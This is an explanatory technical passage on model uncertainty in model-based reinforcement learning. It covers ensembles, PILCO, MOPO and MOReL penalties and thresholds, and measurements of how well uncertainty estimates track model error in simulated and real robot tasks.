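Gaussian processes require a lot of computation with large data sets. In their 2015 account of PILCO, Deisenroth and colleagues report that the computation for each simulated step grows with the square of the number of data points, and they switch to an approximation after 300 points. Neural networks can learn from millions of points, but an ordinary network gives a prediction with no variance.

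An ensemble of networks can be used to estimate model uncertainty. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) train four networks on the same data, each with different initial random weights and a different data order. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* (2018) also trains each network on its own random resample of the data. Training leads the networks to similar predictions where data are plentiful, but they extrapolate differently where data are scarce. Kidambi and colleagues measure the disagreement at a state and action as the largest distance between any two networks' predicted next states.

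Each network can also output its own variance, which estimates the noise in the environment. *All Models are Wrong, Knowing Where is Useful* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2026) uses these variances to represent noise and the disagreement between the networks' predictions to represent lack of data. Suppose one network predicts that a robot will move 1.0 metre and another predicts 1.4 metres, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. The noise variance is 0.09 and the variance between the predictions is 0.04. With enough data, the variance between the predictions should fall to nearly zero, while the noise variance should stay near 0.09.

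Disagreement reveals only the errors that the networks do not share. The average squared error of an ensemble is the sum of two parts:

average squared error = (error of the average prediction)² + variance between the predictions

The agent can compute the variance of its models' predictions without knowing the true outcome, but it can't compute the error of their average. Suppose a mechanical stop keeps a robot arm from moving past 90°, and all the data come from angles below 60°. Three networks that have learned only smooth motion might predict that the next command will take the arm to 98°, 100° and 102°. The standard deviation of these predictions is only 1.6°, but their average is wrong by 10° because the arm stops at 90°.

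Networks in an ensemble usually have the same structure, training method and data, so they can easily share an error. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one such error that comes from training on squared error. When a system can go one of two ways, the prediction with the smallest squared error lies between them. If a ball hits a post and goes either left or right, every network may predict that it goes straight on, and more data would only make them agree more closely on this impossible outcome. A network that also outputs a variance can at least predict a wide spread there, but that spread represents noise in the outcome rather than disagreement between networks.

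Frauenknecht and colleagues state two assumptions that must hold for an ensemble to avoid this problem. The networks must be flexible enough to represent the true dynamics, and their predictions must not all be wrong in the same direction in the region where the agent uses the model. Gaussian processes need similar assumptions, because they compute the variance as if their smoothness assumptions were correct.

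Disagreement can also be high where data are plentiful. Fang and colleagues point out that sudden jumps in the dynamics, such as those caused by contact between objects, can make predictions uncertain even at familiar states and actions. How closely stated uncertainty tracks real error therefore has to be measured.

### From single predictions to a policy's return

In the one-number example, the penalty depended directly on the policy. Real dynamics models instead give an uncertainty for each state and action, so this uncertainty affects a policy's score only through the states and actions in its rollouts.

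Model uncertainty is a different safeguard from a trust region. A policy may differ from the data-collecting policy in every state and still face little uncertainty, as long as the data cover the situations it leads to. For example, if the data come from several policies, a new policy could follow one of them for the first half of a task and another for the second half. But even a small change in policy may take the agent into situations the data don't cover.

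Uncertainty accumulates along a rollout. PILCO describes the predicted state at each step by a mean and a variance. The variance at the next step combines the model's uncertainty about that step with the earlier variance, which the dynamics may enlarge or shrink. Suppose each prediction adds a variance of 0.01. After ten steps, the standard deviation is 0.92 if the dynamics multiply any deviation by 1.2 at each step, and 0.17 if they multiply it by 0.8. The policy affects this factor, because correcting deviations makes them shrink. So two policies with the same model uncertainty at each step can have very different uncertainty about the final state.

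The exact distribution of predicted states soon becomes too complicated to compute, so PILCO replaces it at each step with a normal distribution that has the same mean and variance. Deisenroth and colleagues also tried a faster method, which replaces the Gaussian process's prediction with a straight line near the current mean. This method tends to underestimate the variance, and they think this is the main reason the search got stuck more often at poor policies.

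Deisenroth and Rasmussen also approximate model uncertainty as noise that is independent from one step to the next. But a model that underestimates friction does so at every step. If each step adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, and earlier errors neither grow nor shrink, the standard deviation after ten steps is 0.32 for independent errors and 1.0 for a single error that repeats. Treating the errors as independent can therefore greatly understate the uncertainty of a long rollout.

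With an ensemble, the agent can simulate many possible futures. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* starts with many copies of the current state, called particles, and draws each particle's next state from one of the networks. *Practical Probabilistic Model-based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes this with B networks and P particles per network, and averages all B × P particles to predict the state. If a particle stays with one network for the whole rollout, that network's errors recur as they would in a single wrong model, whereas the errors partly cancel if the particle switches networks at every step.

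Another drawback is that each switch between networks adds their disagreement to the environment's own noise. Frauenknecht and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional random walk, where the rollouts spread out much faster than the real walk. A policy trained on such rollouts is optimized for an environment more random than the real one.

When the model represents its uncertainty, each policy gets a spread of predicted returns instead of a single number. Suppose five networks predict returns of 4.8, 4.9, 5.0, 5.1 and 5.2 for a familiar policy and 1, 3, 6, 8 and 12 for an unfamiliar one. The averages are 5 and 6, and the standard deviations are 0.14 and 3.8. A search that compares averages picks the unfamiliar policy. If it first subtracts one standard deviation, the scores are 4.9 and 2.2, and it picks the familiar one. The predictions are the same under both scoring rules, so the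 choice depends on how the search uses the uncertainty estimate.

### Averaging over plausible models

PILCO scores a policy by its expected cost, the average over all the functions that the Gaussian process still considers possible. Cost is the negative of reward, so the search tries to make it small. The algorithm follows the usual search loop, starting with data from random control signals. Its search in the model repeats two steps until the total expected cost stops falling:

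1. Compute the distribution of predicted states at each time step under the current policy, and add up the expected costs.
2. Calculate how the total would change with each of the policy's parameters, and adjust them to lower it.

A policy that does very well under one plausible function and badly under most others gets a poor score. The calculation in step 2 also includes how each parameter affects the variance, so the search can lower the expected cost by making the outcome more predictable.

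In principle, averaging removes the bias that comes from selecting the policy with the best prediction. If the probabilities are right, each policy's average predicted return is the return the agent should expect, even for the policy the search selects. The real return may still be far below the average, because the average doesn't reflect the spread of possible returns. PILCO also relies on approximations, so its probabilities are never exactly right.

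Whether averaging makes the agent cautious depends on the cost function. If the cost is the squared distance from a target, the expected cost is the squared distance from the mean to the target plus the variance, so uncertainty always makes a policy look worse. Schneider's cart was cautious for a similar reason, since the average included crashes with a very high cost.

Deisenroth and colleagues normally use a cost that levels off:

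c = 1 − exp( −d² / 2w² )

Here d is the distance from the target and w is the width of the low-cost region. Near the target, this cost behaves like a squared distance, and far away it approaches 1. If w = 1 and the predicted state has a mean at distance m from the target and a standard deviation of s, in one dimension, the expected cost is

1 − exp( −m² / 2(1 + s²) ) / √(1 + s²)

| Distance of the mean from the target | Expected cost, s = 0 | Expected cost, s = 1 | Expected cost, s = 3 |
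|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.29 | 0.68 |
| 1 | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

When the mean is at the target, uncertainty can only raise the expected cost, which goes from 0 to 0.29 as the standard deviation increases from 0 to 1. At distance 3, the cost is already close to its maximum, so ending up farther away would add almost nothing, while ending up closer would reduce it a lot. The same increase in uncertainty therefore lowers the expected cost from 0.99 to 0.93. A small amount of uncertainty lowers the expected cost once the mean is more than one width from the target.

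The search therefore favours unfamiliar states until it finds a way to get near the target, and predictable ones after that. Deisenroth and colleagues present this as an advantage because the agent explores without being instructed to. When it visits a poorly modelled region, the new data reduce the uncertainty there, and the next search uses a better model. PILCO can always collect new data in another trial. In offline reinforcement learning, the data set is fixed, so the agent would take the same risk without being able to learn from the result.

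### Subtracting a penalty

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) is designed for fixed data sets and subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from every predicted reward. Yu and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a policy's penalised return is never higher than its true return.

The proof starts with an exact formula for the error in a predicted return:

Ĵ(π) − J(π) = γ × (discounted sum of G(s, a) over the policy's rollouts in the model)

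G(s, a) is the difference, averaged over chance, between the true return that the policy would collect from the next state the model predicts and from the real next state. If the policy runs in the model for some number of steps and then switches to the real environment, each extra step in the model changes the return by γG, discounted to the time of that step. Adding up these changes gives the formula for the difference between the predicted and the true return.

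The true return is therefore what the policy would collect in the model if each reward were r − γG. The agent cannot calculate G, because G depends on true returns from states the agent may never have visited, but it can bound G. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the return from any state lies between 0 and R/(1 − γ), so the size of G is at most R/(1 − γ) times the total variation distance between the predicted and real next-state distributions.

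Now suppose there is an uncertainty estimate u(s, a) that is never smaller than this distance. The penalised reward is

r̃(s, a) = r(s, a) − λu(s, a), where λ = γR/(1 − γ)

and the return computed with r̃ in the model is at most the true return. With R = 1 and γ = 0.9, λ is 9. An uncertainty of 0.01 at every step then costs 0.09 per step and 0.9 in total, out of a largest possible return of 10. An uncertainty of 0.1 costs 0.9 per step, almost the whole reward. At γ = 0.99, λ is 99, and an uncertainty of only 0.01 has about the same effect.

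Unlike Janner and colleagues' bound, this bound has no term for policy shift. A policy very different from the one that collected the data can keep nearly all its predicted return if u is small along its rollouts. But u must bound the model's error everywhere, including where there is no data and the agent cannot check whether it does.

Yu and colleagues also derive a guarantee for the policy π̂ with the highest penalised return. For every other policy π,

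J(π̂) ≥ J(π) − 2λU(π)

where U(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. The true return of π̂ is at least its penalised return, which is at least the penalised return of π. The latter can be below π's true return by λU(π) because the model may underestimate π by that much, and by another λU(π) because of the penalty itself.

Applied to the data-collecting policy, this guarantee limits how much worse π̂ can be than that policy. With γ = 0.9 and u = 0.01 at every step, U is 0.1 and the loss is at most 1.8. If another policy's true return is 3 points higher than the data-collecting policy's and its uncertainty is also 0.01 at every step, then π̂ is at least 1.2 points better than the data-collecting policy. If the other policy's uncertainty is 0.03 instead, the subtracted amount is 5.4, which exceeds its 3-point advantage, so it no longer guarantees an improvement.

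The practical algorithm trains an ensemble once on the fixed data. It then simulates short rollouts from recorded states, subtracts the penalty from each predicted reward, and trains the policy on a mixture of recorded and simulated steps. It sets u to the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts for the next state and reward. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this estimate has no theoretical guarantee. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) likewise calls the ensemble estimates heuristics that stand in for a bound no one can compute.

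This estimate comes from the standard deviations that the networks predict, though later accounts often describe it as the disagreement between the networks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, says that methods in the style of MOPO typically use ensemble disagreement. If two networks predict positions of 0 and 10, each with a standard deviation of 0.1, their disagreement is very large, but Yu and colleagues' estimate is only 0.1. A slippery surface would get a high penalty even if the agent knew it well, and no amount of data could remove that penalty.

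Because u is no longer a true bound on the model's error, the theory no longer determines λ, and the user chooses it by hand. λ should be larger if u understates the error and smaller if u overstates it. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) therefore claims safe improvement over the data-collecting policy only if the uncertainty is well calibrated and λ is well chosen.

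### Stopping at a threshold

Kidambi and colleagues, who published MOReL at about the same time, draw a line between predictions that the agent may use and those it may not. Their method has four steps:

1. Learn a dynamics model from the fixed data.
2. Label a state-action pair "known" if one can guarantee that the model's error there, in total variation distance, is at most α. Label all other pairs "unknown".
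3. Change the model so that every unknown pair leads to an extra state called HALT, which the agent can never leave and where it receives a reward of −κ at every step.
4. Search for the best policy in the changed model.

A state-action pair is labeled known only if the model's accuracy there can be guaranteed, so a pair may be labeled unknown even if the model is right about it. The analysis assumes that rewards lie between −R and R, and sets the penalty κ to R. Entering HALT is then as bad as the worst possible future, so a false prediction of high reward beyond the known region cannot raise a policy's score.

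Inside the known region, the model can still be wrong by up to α. Kidambi and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the changed model exceeds its true return by at most 2γRα/(1 − γ)², plus a term for any error in the predicted starting states. With R = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.01, the first term is 1.8, while returns can range from −10 to 10.

The return in the changed model can be much lower than the true return if the policy soon reaches an unknown pair. The extra shortfall is at most 2R/(1 − γ) times the average of γᵀ, where T is the number of steps before the policy first reaches an unknown pair in the real environment. With the same numbers, this bound is 11.8 for a policy that reaches an unknown pair after 5 steps, 2.4 after 20 steps and 0.1 after 50. The data therefore do not have to cover everything a good policy might eventually do, as long as the policy keeps to known pairs for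 long enough.

A threshold still works even though a Gaussian process's variance levels off far from the data. In the earlier example with a length-scale of 1, a threshold of 0.5 makes everything more than about 0.83 from the single observation unknown. Distances of 3 and 30 look equally uncertain, but both should lead to HALT anyway.

*Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes the two methods as truncation and a negative bonus. Yu and colleagues argue for the negative bonus because it lets a policy take a few risky actions and then return to familiar states. Suppose a robot must cross one poorly modelled step to reach a region worth 5 points more. If the penalty for that step is 2, crossing still raises the policy's score by 3. With truncation, if the step's uncertainty exceeds the threshold, a rollout that enters it ends in HALT and cannot collect the reward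 on the other side, however large. But uncertainty just below the threshold doesn't lower the score, so the search can exploit any model errors that remain there.

In practice, Kidambi and colleagues label a state-action pair known if the largest disagreement among their four networks is below a threshold the user sets. This test checks agreement instead of guaranteeing accuracy, so it can miss an error that all four networks share.

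Some loss from caution is unavoidable with fixed data. For long horizons, Kidambi and colleagues construct environments in which every offline method falls short of the best policy, and the shortfall grows with how often the best policy uses state-action pairs missing from the data. Their own method's worst-case shortfall is close to this minimum.

Later methods have changed both the threshold and what happens when a rollout reaches it. Frauenknecht and colleagues use two limits, one on the uncertainty of each step and one on the total along the rollout. The second catches small errors that accumulate. If the limits are 0.1 per step and 1 in total, a rollout with an uncertainty of 0.09 at every step stays within the first limit but exceeds the second at the twelfth step. A rollout that reaches either limit ends, without HALT's heavy penalty. In their setting the agent keeps collecting data,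 so the region where it can use the model grows and rollouts can become longer.

Fang and colleagues combine a threshold with a penalty. Their model gives each possible next state a number, called an energy, that is low for plausible outcomes. If the model finds no next state with a low enough energy, the rollout stops. Otherwise the method subtracts a penalty for disagreement in predicted future return instead of in the next state. They argue that disagreement about the next state can be a poor guide to overestimated return, because a one-centimetre difference in the predicted position of a robot's foot may be harmless on open ground but cause a fall at the top of a staircase.

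Their formula counts all reward after a rollout stops as zero. This is pessimistic if future rewards would be positive, but if most rewards are negative, stopping would look attractive and the search might favor policies that lead to unfamiliar states. Kidambi and colleagues' HALT state avoids this problem because its reward is the lowest possible.

### Rewarding uncertainty in order to explore

An agent that can collect more data can use uncertainty to decide where to explore, by adding it to the score as a bonus instead of subtracting it as a penalty. In the example with five networks, adding one standard deviation gives the familiar policy a score of 5.1 and the unfamiliar one a score of 9.8. If the unfamiliar policy performs badly when tried, the agent has used a trial but gained data where its model was weakest.

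*M3PO* (Narendra, Makarov and Panov, 2025) gives such a bonus after each real step. It compares the model's predicted return with an estimate based on the observed reward and next state, and treats the size of the gap as a sign of uncertainty. The bonus raises the advantage of actions with a larger gap than average and lowers it for those with a smaller one.

Two limits keep the bonus from dominating the policy update. The bonus can never exceed the size of the original advantage, so an advantage of 1 can rise to at most 2, and an advantage of −1 to at most 0. The update also gives no credit for changing an action's probability by more than about 20% at once, so small policy steps still act as a safeguard even though uncertainty raises the score. Narendra and colleagues also suggest reducing the bonus towards zero during training, so that the final policy is optimized only for the real reward.

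Separating lack of data from noise is especially important for exploration. Prediction error is large wherever outcomes are random, even if the model has their average exactly right. A bonus based on this error can keep drawing the agent back to a noisy state where it has nothing more to learn. *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models* names exploration as a promising use for ensembles because their disagreement isolates the uncertainty that data can reduce.

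*Optimistic Model Rollouts for Pessimistic Offline Policy Optimization* (2024) trains two policies from a fixed data set. The optimistic policy receives a bonus for ensemble disagreement and only generates rollouts in the model. The cautious policy learns from those rollouts with a penalty for the same disagreement, and is the one the agent finally uses. A bonus for uncertainty would normally be a mistake with a fixed data set because, as Yu and colleagues note, errors in unfamiliar states can help an agent that later visits those states and corrects the errors, but harm one that cannot. Here the optimistic policy never acts in the real environment, so its mistakes waste only computing time. Its rollouts contain no new information about the environment, but they give the cautious policy a wider range of simulated situations than it would have reached by itself.

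## Measurements of model error and uncertainty under new policies

Limiting how far the policy shifts makes sense if the model's error grows as the policy moves away from the data, and penalizing uncertainty makes sense if the uncertainty grows along with the error. Researchers can test both assumptions by running new policies and comparing the model's predictions with what happens.

### How fast error grows with policy shift

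Janner and colleagues trained a dynamics model on data from one policy, then kept optimising the policy without retraining the model. They measured the model's error on each resulting policy and that policy's KL divergence from the data-collecting policy. The error rose with the divergence. They repeated the measurement with different amounts of data from the original policy. More data lowered the model's error on that policy and made the error rise more slowly as later policies diverged from it.

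Their return bound had assumed something much worse. In effect, it lets the model's error grow by 2 for each unit of policy shift, however much data the model has seen. They replace this worst case with a measured slope s:

e′ ≈ e + s × p

Here e is the error on the old policy's data, p is the policy shift, and e′ is the error under the new policy. Short rollouts are worth using only if e′ is smaller than p, so the slope of e′ against p must be below 1. The table shows the effect of this slope, up to the worst case of 2, for e = 0.002, p = 0.01, γ = 0.9 and a maximum reward of 1.

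| Slope s | Estimated error e′ | Best rollout length | Penalty at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.003 | 12 | 1.28 |
| 0.3 | 0.005 | 7 | 1.66 |
| 0.6 | 0.008 | 3 | 1.94 |
| 2 | 0.022 | 0 | 2.00 |

Using a measured slope turns the bound from a guarantee into an estimate. The slope describes the policies that one optimisation run produced, and measuring it takes real data from new policies, which the model was meant to reduce the need for. Janner and colleagues plotted the error against KL divergence, but the bound uses total variation distance, so the measured slope only roughly fits the formula.

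Model error may rise on average with distance from the data without rising for every prediction. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the error at each step of simulated rollouts. As a rollout moved away from the data, the error jumped at some steps and then often fell back, rather than climbing steadily. Some predictions far from any recorded state were accurate.

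### Whether uncertainty rises with the error

Lu and colleagues also compared six uncertainty estimates with the true squared error of the predicted next state. They used two simulated robots with deterministic dynamics, the two-legged HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper.

In one test, they trained an ensemble on each data set and measured its errors on data that other policies had collected with the same robot. In the other, they let a search exploit the model by training policies inside it for 500 iterations without a penalty. They picked the five policies whose returns the model overestimated most and recorded the uncertainty at every step of their simulated rollouts. They then set the true simulator to each of those states, applied the same action, and compared the outcome with the prediction.

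The table gives rank correlations for four of the estimates. A value of 1 means that ranking by uncertainty gives the same order as ranking by error, and 0 means that the two rankings are unrelated.

| Uncertainty estimate | HalfCheetah, other data sets | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, other data sets | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest spread any network predicts (used in MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
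| Largest disagreement between two networks (used in MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the whole ensemble | 0.82 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| KL divergence of one network from the others | 0.03 | −0.02 | 0.11 | 0.22 |

The first three estimates rise with the error, even for policies that exploit the model. On HalfCheetah, their correlations with the error fall by about 0.2 when the policies come from a search, and Lu and colleagues conclude that these estimates need improvement for the errors that matter most. On Hopper, the correlations are almost the same with or without the search. The last estimate, which other researchers had designed for agents with much less data, is nearly useless in three of the four columns.

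The networks' predicted spread is meant to represent noise, yet in simulators without noise it ranks errors nearly as well as disagreement between the networks does. This is because a network learns to predict a wide spread where it fits the data badly. On a robot with real noise, the spread would reflect both noise and model error.

Methods that stop a rollout at a threshold must detect the worst errors. Lu and colleagues labelled the largest 1% of errors as spikes and measured how well each uncertainty estimate detected them. The ensemble's standard deviation was higher at a randomly chosen spike than at a randomly chosen ordinary step 93% of the time. Because spikes are rare, roughly three out of four flagged steps were still false alarms (average precision 0.25), compared with 99 out of 100 under random flagging.

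The same estimates were worse indicators of how far a state was from the data. The corresponding figure was 79% for the most distant 10% of states, against 90% for the largest 10% of errors. A neural network can give two very different inputs almost the same internal representation, so it may process an unfamiliar state much like a familiar one. Lu and colleagues think this may partly explain why model-based methods succeed, because a penalty for uncertainty still lets the policy use accurate predictions far from the data.

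*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (2026) reported less favourable results for five copies of a world model that predicts learned features of future observations. The copies' disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the error when the actions came from policies that performed the task, but 0.03 when the actions were random. The correlation weakened when either the starting situation or the later actions were unfamiliar. Combining disagreement with a measure of closeness to the training data ranked the errors better than disagreement alone.

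The models' predictions for different actions also differed less than the real outcomes did, and they drifted towards outcomes in the training data. If all copies of a model drift this way, they could agree with one another and all be wrong. This is only a possible explanation, because the experiments did not confirm the full pattern that the researchers had specified in advance.

To set a penalty, an uncertainty estimate needs the right scale as well as the right ranking. If the estimated uncertainties are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and the errors are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the rank correlation is 1, but a penalty that uses these uncertainties without rescaling them is ten times too small. *UNIQ* (2026) notes that the scale of ensemble disagreement depends on the task and corrects it by conformal calibration, which sets the scale from errors on held-out data. Lu and colleagues found that the scale can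 also depend on the number of networks. An estimate that takes the largest value in the ensemble tends to increase as networks are added, so a penalty weight chosen for four networks may be wrong for ten. Calibration helps with both problems on familiar data, but it may not hold for new policies, because the held-out data come from the old ones.

### Errors that more data do not remove

If the networks in an ensemble cannot represent the true dynamics, they may all agree on a wrong model, however much data they have. Talvitie, Shao and colleagues (2024) call this model inadequacy in *Bounding-Box Inference for Error-Aware Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, and they built a small problem, Go-Right, to study it.

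In Go-Right, an agent walks ten steps down a hallway towards a prize. A status light moves through three brightness levels in a fixed pattern, and the agent wins only if it arrives as the light reaches full brightness. Two prize lights then come on. The problem is deterministic, but predicting the status light requires the last two observations, and the model uses only the current one. When the agent reaches the end of the hallway, the model gives each prize light a one-in-three chance of coming on. It treats the two lights as independent, so it predicts a win with probability 1/9.

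The agent in these experiments relies less on a predicted return when that prediction is more uncertain, and Talvitie and colleagues compared several ways to measure the uncertainty. Summing the predicted variance of every part of the next state made the agent too cautious. One part of the state, a status light, is always hard to predict but rarely matters, so the agent made little use of the model and learned about as well as an agent without a model. A better measure was the variance of the predicted return across 10 or 40 sampled rollouts, which ignores uncertainty that doesn't affect the reward.

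A second version of the task had ten prize lights instead of two and was otherwise unchanged. With ten lights, the model predicted a win with probability 1/59,049. Among 40 rollouts that each reached the prize location once, the chance of at least one win fell from 99% to below 0.1%. The variance from the prize was about 5,800 times smaller, although the model was more wrong about the cases in which the agent was certain to win. Agents that relied on this variance did worse than an agent without a model.

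Talvitie and colleagues propose bounding-box inference, which tracks the lowest and highest value that each quantity could take and ignores the predicted probabilities. It uses the gap between the lowest and highest possible return as the uncertainty. With hand-coded models, the extra lights did not affect it. However, the method is too cautious because it assumes that all quantities can reach their extremes at once. In neural networks, the bounds can also widen from layer to layer, and the agent then uses the model less.

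Results were less clear in Acrobot, a standard problem in which a two-jointed arm with one motor must swing its tip upwards. With models built from regression trees, every uncertainty measure prevented the failures that occurred when the agent relied on the model everywhere. The simple sum of predicted variances, which had been too cautious in Go-Right, performed best, and Talvitie and colleagues could not explain why it did. In the other three Acrobot experiments, which included versions with neural networks and an irrelevant random input, the agents that learned fastest used ranges or uncertainty about the return.

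### Predicted and real success rates of robots

Many recent world models for robots take a camera image and a series of commanded movements and generate video predicting what the cameras will show next. A policy can act on this video as if it were real, so researchers can run the same policies in the model and on the robot and compare their success rates.

In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025), Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics Team fine-tuned the video generator Veo 2 on robot data and checked its predictions against more than 1,600 real trials on a two-armed robot. Across 80 combinations of familiar scenes and instructions, the fine-tuned model ranked eight policies accurately but predicted lower success rates than the real ones.

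The team then changed the scenes by adding a coloured cloth, a small or large soft toy as a distraction, or an unfamiliar object for the robot to handle. For the strongest policy, predicted and real success rates across these changes had a Pearson correlation (a measure of how closely points follow a straight line) of 0.86. The mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. For each case, the violation is the largest real difference in success between it and any case that the model wrongly ranks above or below it, and the mean is taken over all cases. For example, if three policies really succeed 80%, 70% and 40% of the time and the model predicts 50%, 60% and 20%, the model has swapped the first two. The violation is 0.1 for each of them and 0 for the third, or 0.07 on average. The measure does not reflect that all three predictions are too low.

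All eight policies were versions of one system, so these experiments tested new scenes more than new kinds of behaviour. *PlayWorld* (2026) comes closer to testing unfamiliar policies. Its model learned from a single policy that played with objects autonomously, and the researchers tested it on policies with other architectures, training data and tasks. Real and simulated results had a correlation of 0.88, based on 20 real and 50 simulated trials per policy. World models trained on human play did worst and often produced blurry predictions. The variety in human play apparently did not match the policies' behaviour.

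*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports a higher correlation, 0.98, with a rank violation of only 0.002, for six policies in 90 sessions each. In that test the model received each policy's sequence of actions, so the policy did not react to generated images. During policy search in a model, the policy does react to them, so a wrong image can cause a different action, which leads to another unfamiliar image.

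*ProWorld* (2026) includes the feedback and still reaches a correlation of 0.95 over 12 combinations of policy and task, compared with 0.33 and 0.67 for two other world models. But a correlation that mixes tasks can be high because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose one policy succeeds 80% of the time on an easy task and 10% on a hard one, while a second policy succeeds 90% and 20% of the time. If a model predicts 90% and 20% for the first policy and 80% and 10% for the second, the correlation over all four cases is 0.96, although the model ranks the worse policy higher on both tasks.

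Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *WorldFailBench*, avoid this problem by computing the correlation within each task and then averaging over tasks. They tested seven world models with five policies on 20 two-armed tasks, using a conventional simulator as the reference. The correlations ranged from −0.31 to 0.60. Success rates from two runs of the policies in the reference simulator had a correlation of 0.94, so chance in the reference runs does not explain the low correlations. These figures are more relevant to policy search than the mixed ones, because a policy search also compares policies on a given task.

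World models can underestimate or overestimate absolute success rates. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that pretrained world models underestimated success, and that fine-tuning on data from the robot raised the correlation to 0.87. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), two world models made the tasks look easier than they were. That comparison had only three policies and five real trials for each policy and task, so chance may have affected it substantially.

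Some models overestimate weak policies the most. When ProWorld's training data contain no failures, the line that best fits its predictions gives a success rate of 26% for a policy whose real rate is 10%. Including recorded failures in the training data lowers the prediction to 19%. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces a similar error in its baseline model to failed grasps, which the model showed as completed. A policy search can exploit this kind of error, because a policy that misses the object gets credit for picking it up. Further training reduced the model's average error in success rate from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, again measured against a simulator.

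World models also tend to underestimate how much a change in the scene affects a policy's success. Zhang and colleagues selected 60 pairs of nearby conditions between which a policy's success changed sharply in the reference simulator. In 95% of the comparisons, the world models predicted too small a change. In one case, turning a bottle by a further 20 degrees lowered the real success rate from 100% to 0%. Four of the seven models predicted an increase, one predicted no change, and two predicted a fall of 20 percentage points.

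A model may predict a policy's success rate roughly correctly but be wrong about why the policy fails. In a task of arranging blocks by size, one policy failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of the reference runs and failed when placing a block in 16%. In one world model, these rates were 6% and 46%. Policy search in that model would focus mostly on placing blocks, even though the policy's main weakness is its grasp.

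### Policies found by a search

In these robot comparisons, the researchers chose the policies before they saw the model's predictions. A search, by contrast, tends to pick policies that the model overestimates, and the effect grows with the number of candidates. Suppose many policies all have a real success rate of 50%, and the model's errors are independent, zero on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The policy with the highest prediction will look better than it is by an average of about 7 points among eight such policies, and about 16 points among 1,000. The overestimate can be larger in a real search, which can also move towards regions where the model's errors are larger.

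Policy search can still exploit a model that usually underestimates success. It only has to find one policy whose return the model greatly overestimates, and that policy may be unlike any used to test the model. The Gemini Robotics Team's model underestimated success on average, but it sometimes made objects appear from nowhere while the robot was handling something else. A policy that triggered this error at the right moment might appear to complete a task that it had failed.

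Lu and colleagues' exploiting policies come closest to a direct test because they came from a search, although that search ignored uncertainty. A search that penalizes uncertainty moves towards policies whose errors the penalty doesn't capture, and uncertainty may be less closely related to error for those policies than for the ones tested. Measuring this would require repeating the experiment with policies trained under the penalty.

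Policies don't always exploit model error, however. Janner and colleagues found that predicted and true returns were highly correlated for a Hopper policy trained on short rollouts. For their other simulated robots, the model usually predicted lower returns than the policies collected. They had updated the model with new data throughout training, so the final policies were not far from the data, and these results do not show what would happen with a fixed model.

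Distance from the starting policy may also be a poor measure of how much a search has exploited an error. *CriticHack* (2026) optimised robot policies against learned visual rewards, where the errors are in the reward instead of the dynamics. The policies ended at broadly similar KL divergences from the initial policy, and the small differences did not explain why some policies performed better than others.

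## Training experiments with new data after each round of updates

When an agent runs its new policy in the environment after each round of updates, it collects data from the situations the policy leads to. If the policy search has exploited an error in the model, these data usually show the true outcome, and refitting the model corrects the error. The agent may then exploit a different error in the next round, so its performance can keep rising and falling. A safeguard should limit these drops in performance, but it must also let the agent collect data that improve the model.

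Most methods tested in this setting combine several safeguards, so a method's success is weak evidence for any one of them. Experiments that change only one part of a method are more informative.

### PILCO with and without model uncertainty

An early experiment with PILCO tested model uncertainty without limiting how far the policy could move in each round. In the simulated task, a cart has to swing up a hanging pendulum and then balance it upright. Deisenroth and colleagues compared the normal algorithm, which averages over all the functions that remain plausible under its Gaussian process, with a version that used only the average prediction and discarded the variance. The normal algorithm had an average success rate of 94.52%, compared with 0% for the version without model uncertainty.

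Such a large difference is strong evidence that uncertainty mattered in this task. The first data came from random motor commands, which rarely bring the pendulum near the upright position, so the model had to extrapolate to the states that mattered most. Without uncertainty, its predicted rollouts ended in essentially arbitrary states, none of them close to the target. PILCO's cost function is nearly flat that far away, so small policy changes barely changed the predicted cost, and the search had no direction to follow. When uncertainty is included, part of the predicted distribution reaches the target, and the predicted cost falls when a policy change brings more of it there. The experiment therefore shows that uncertainty can guide a search, but it doesn't show how well uncertainty prevents model exploitation, because the version without it did not fail by finding a policy that looked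 falsely good.

Deisenroth and colleagues also measured what happens when the agent understates its uncertainty instead of ignoring it. Policies learned with their faster approximation, which tends to underestimate the variance, succeeded in about 83% of the cart tests, compared with about 95% for the standard approximation. On a double pendulum with two motors, the figures were about 80% and 95%. They repeated the learning from eight random starts and tested each policy from 20 starting positions. The faster method also changes the average prediction a little, so the variance may not explain the whole difference.

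PILCO needed very little experience, on real machines as well as in simulation:

| Task | Setting | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swing up and balance a pendulum on a cart | Real | 17.5 seconds | Learned the task in a handful of trials |
| Stack foam blocks with a robot arm | Real | 50 seconds per controller, 230 seconds in total | Placed blocks about as accurately as the noise allowed |
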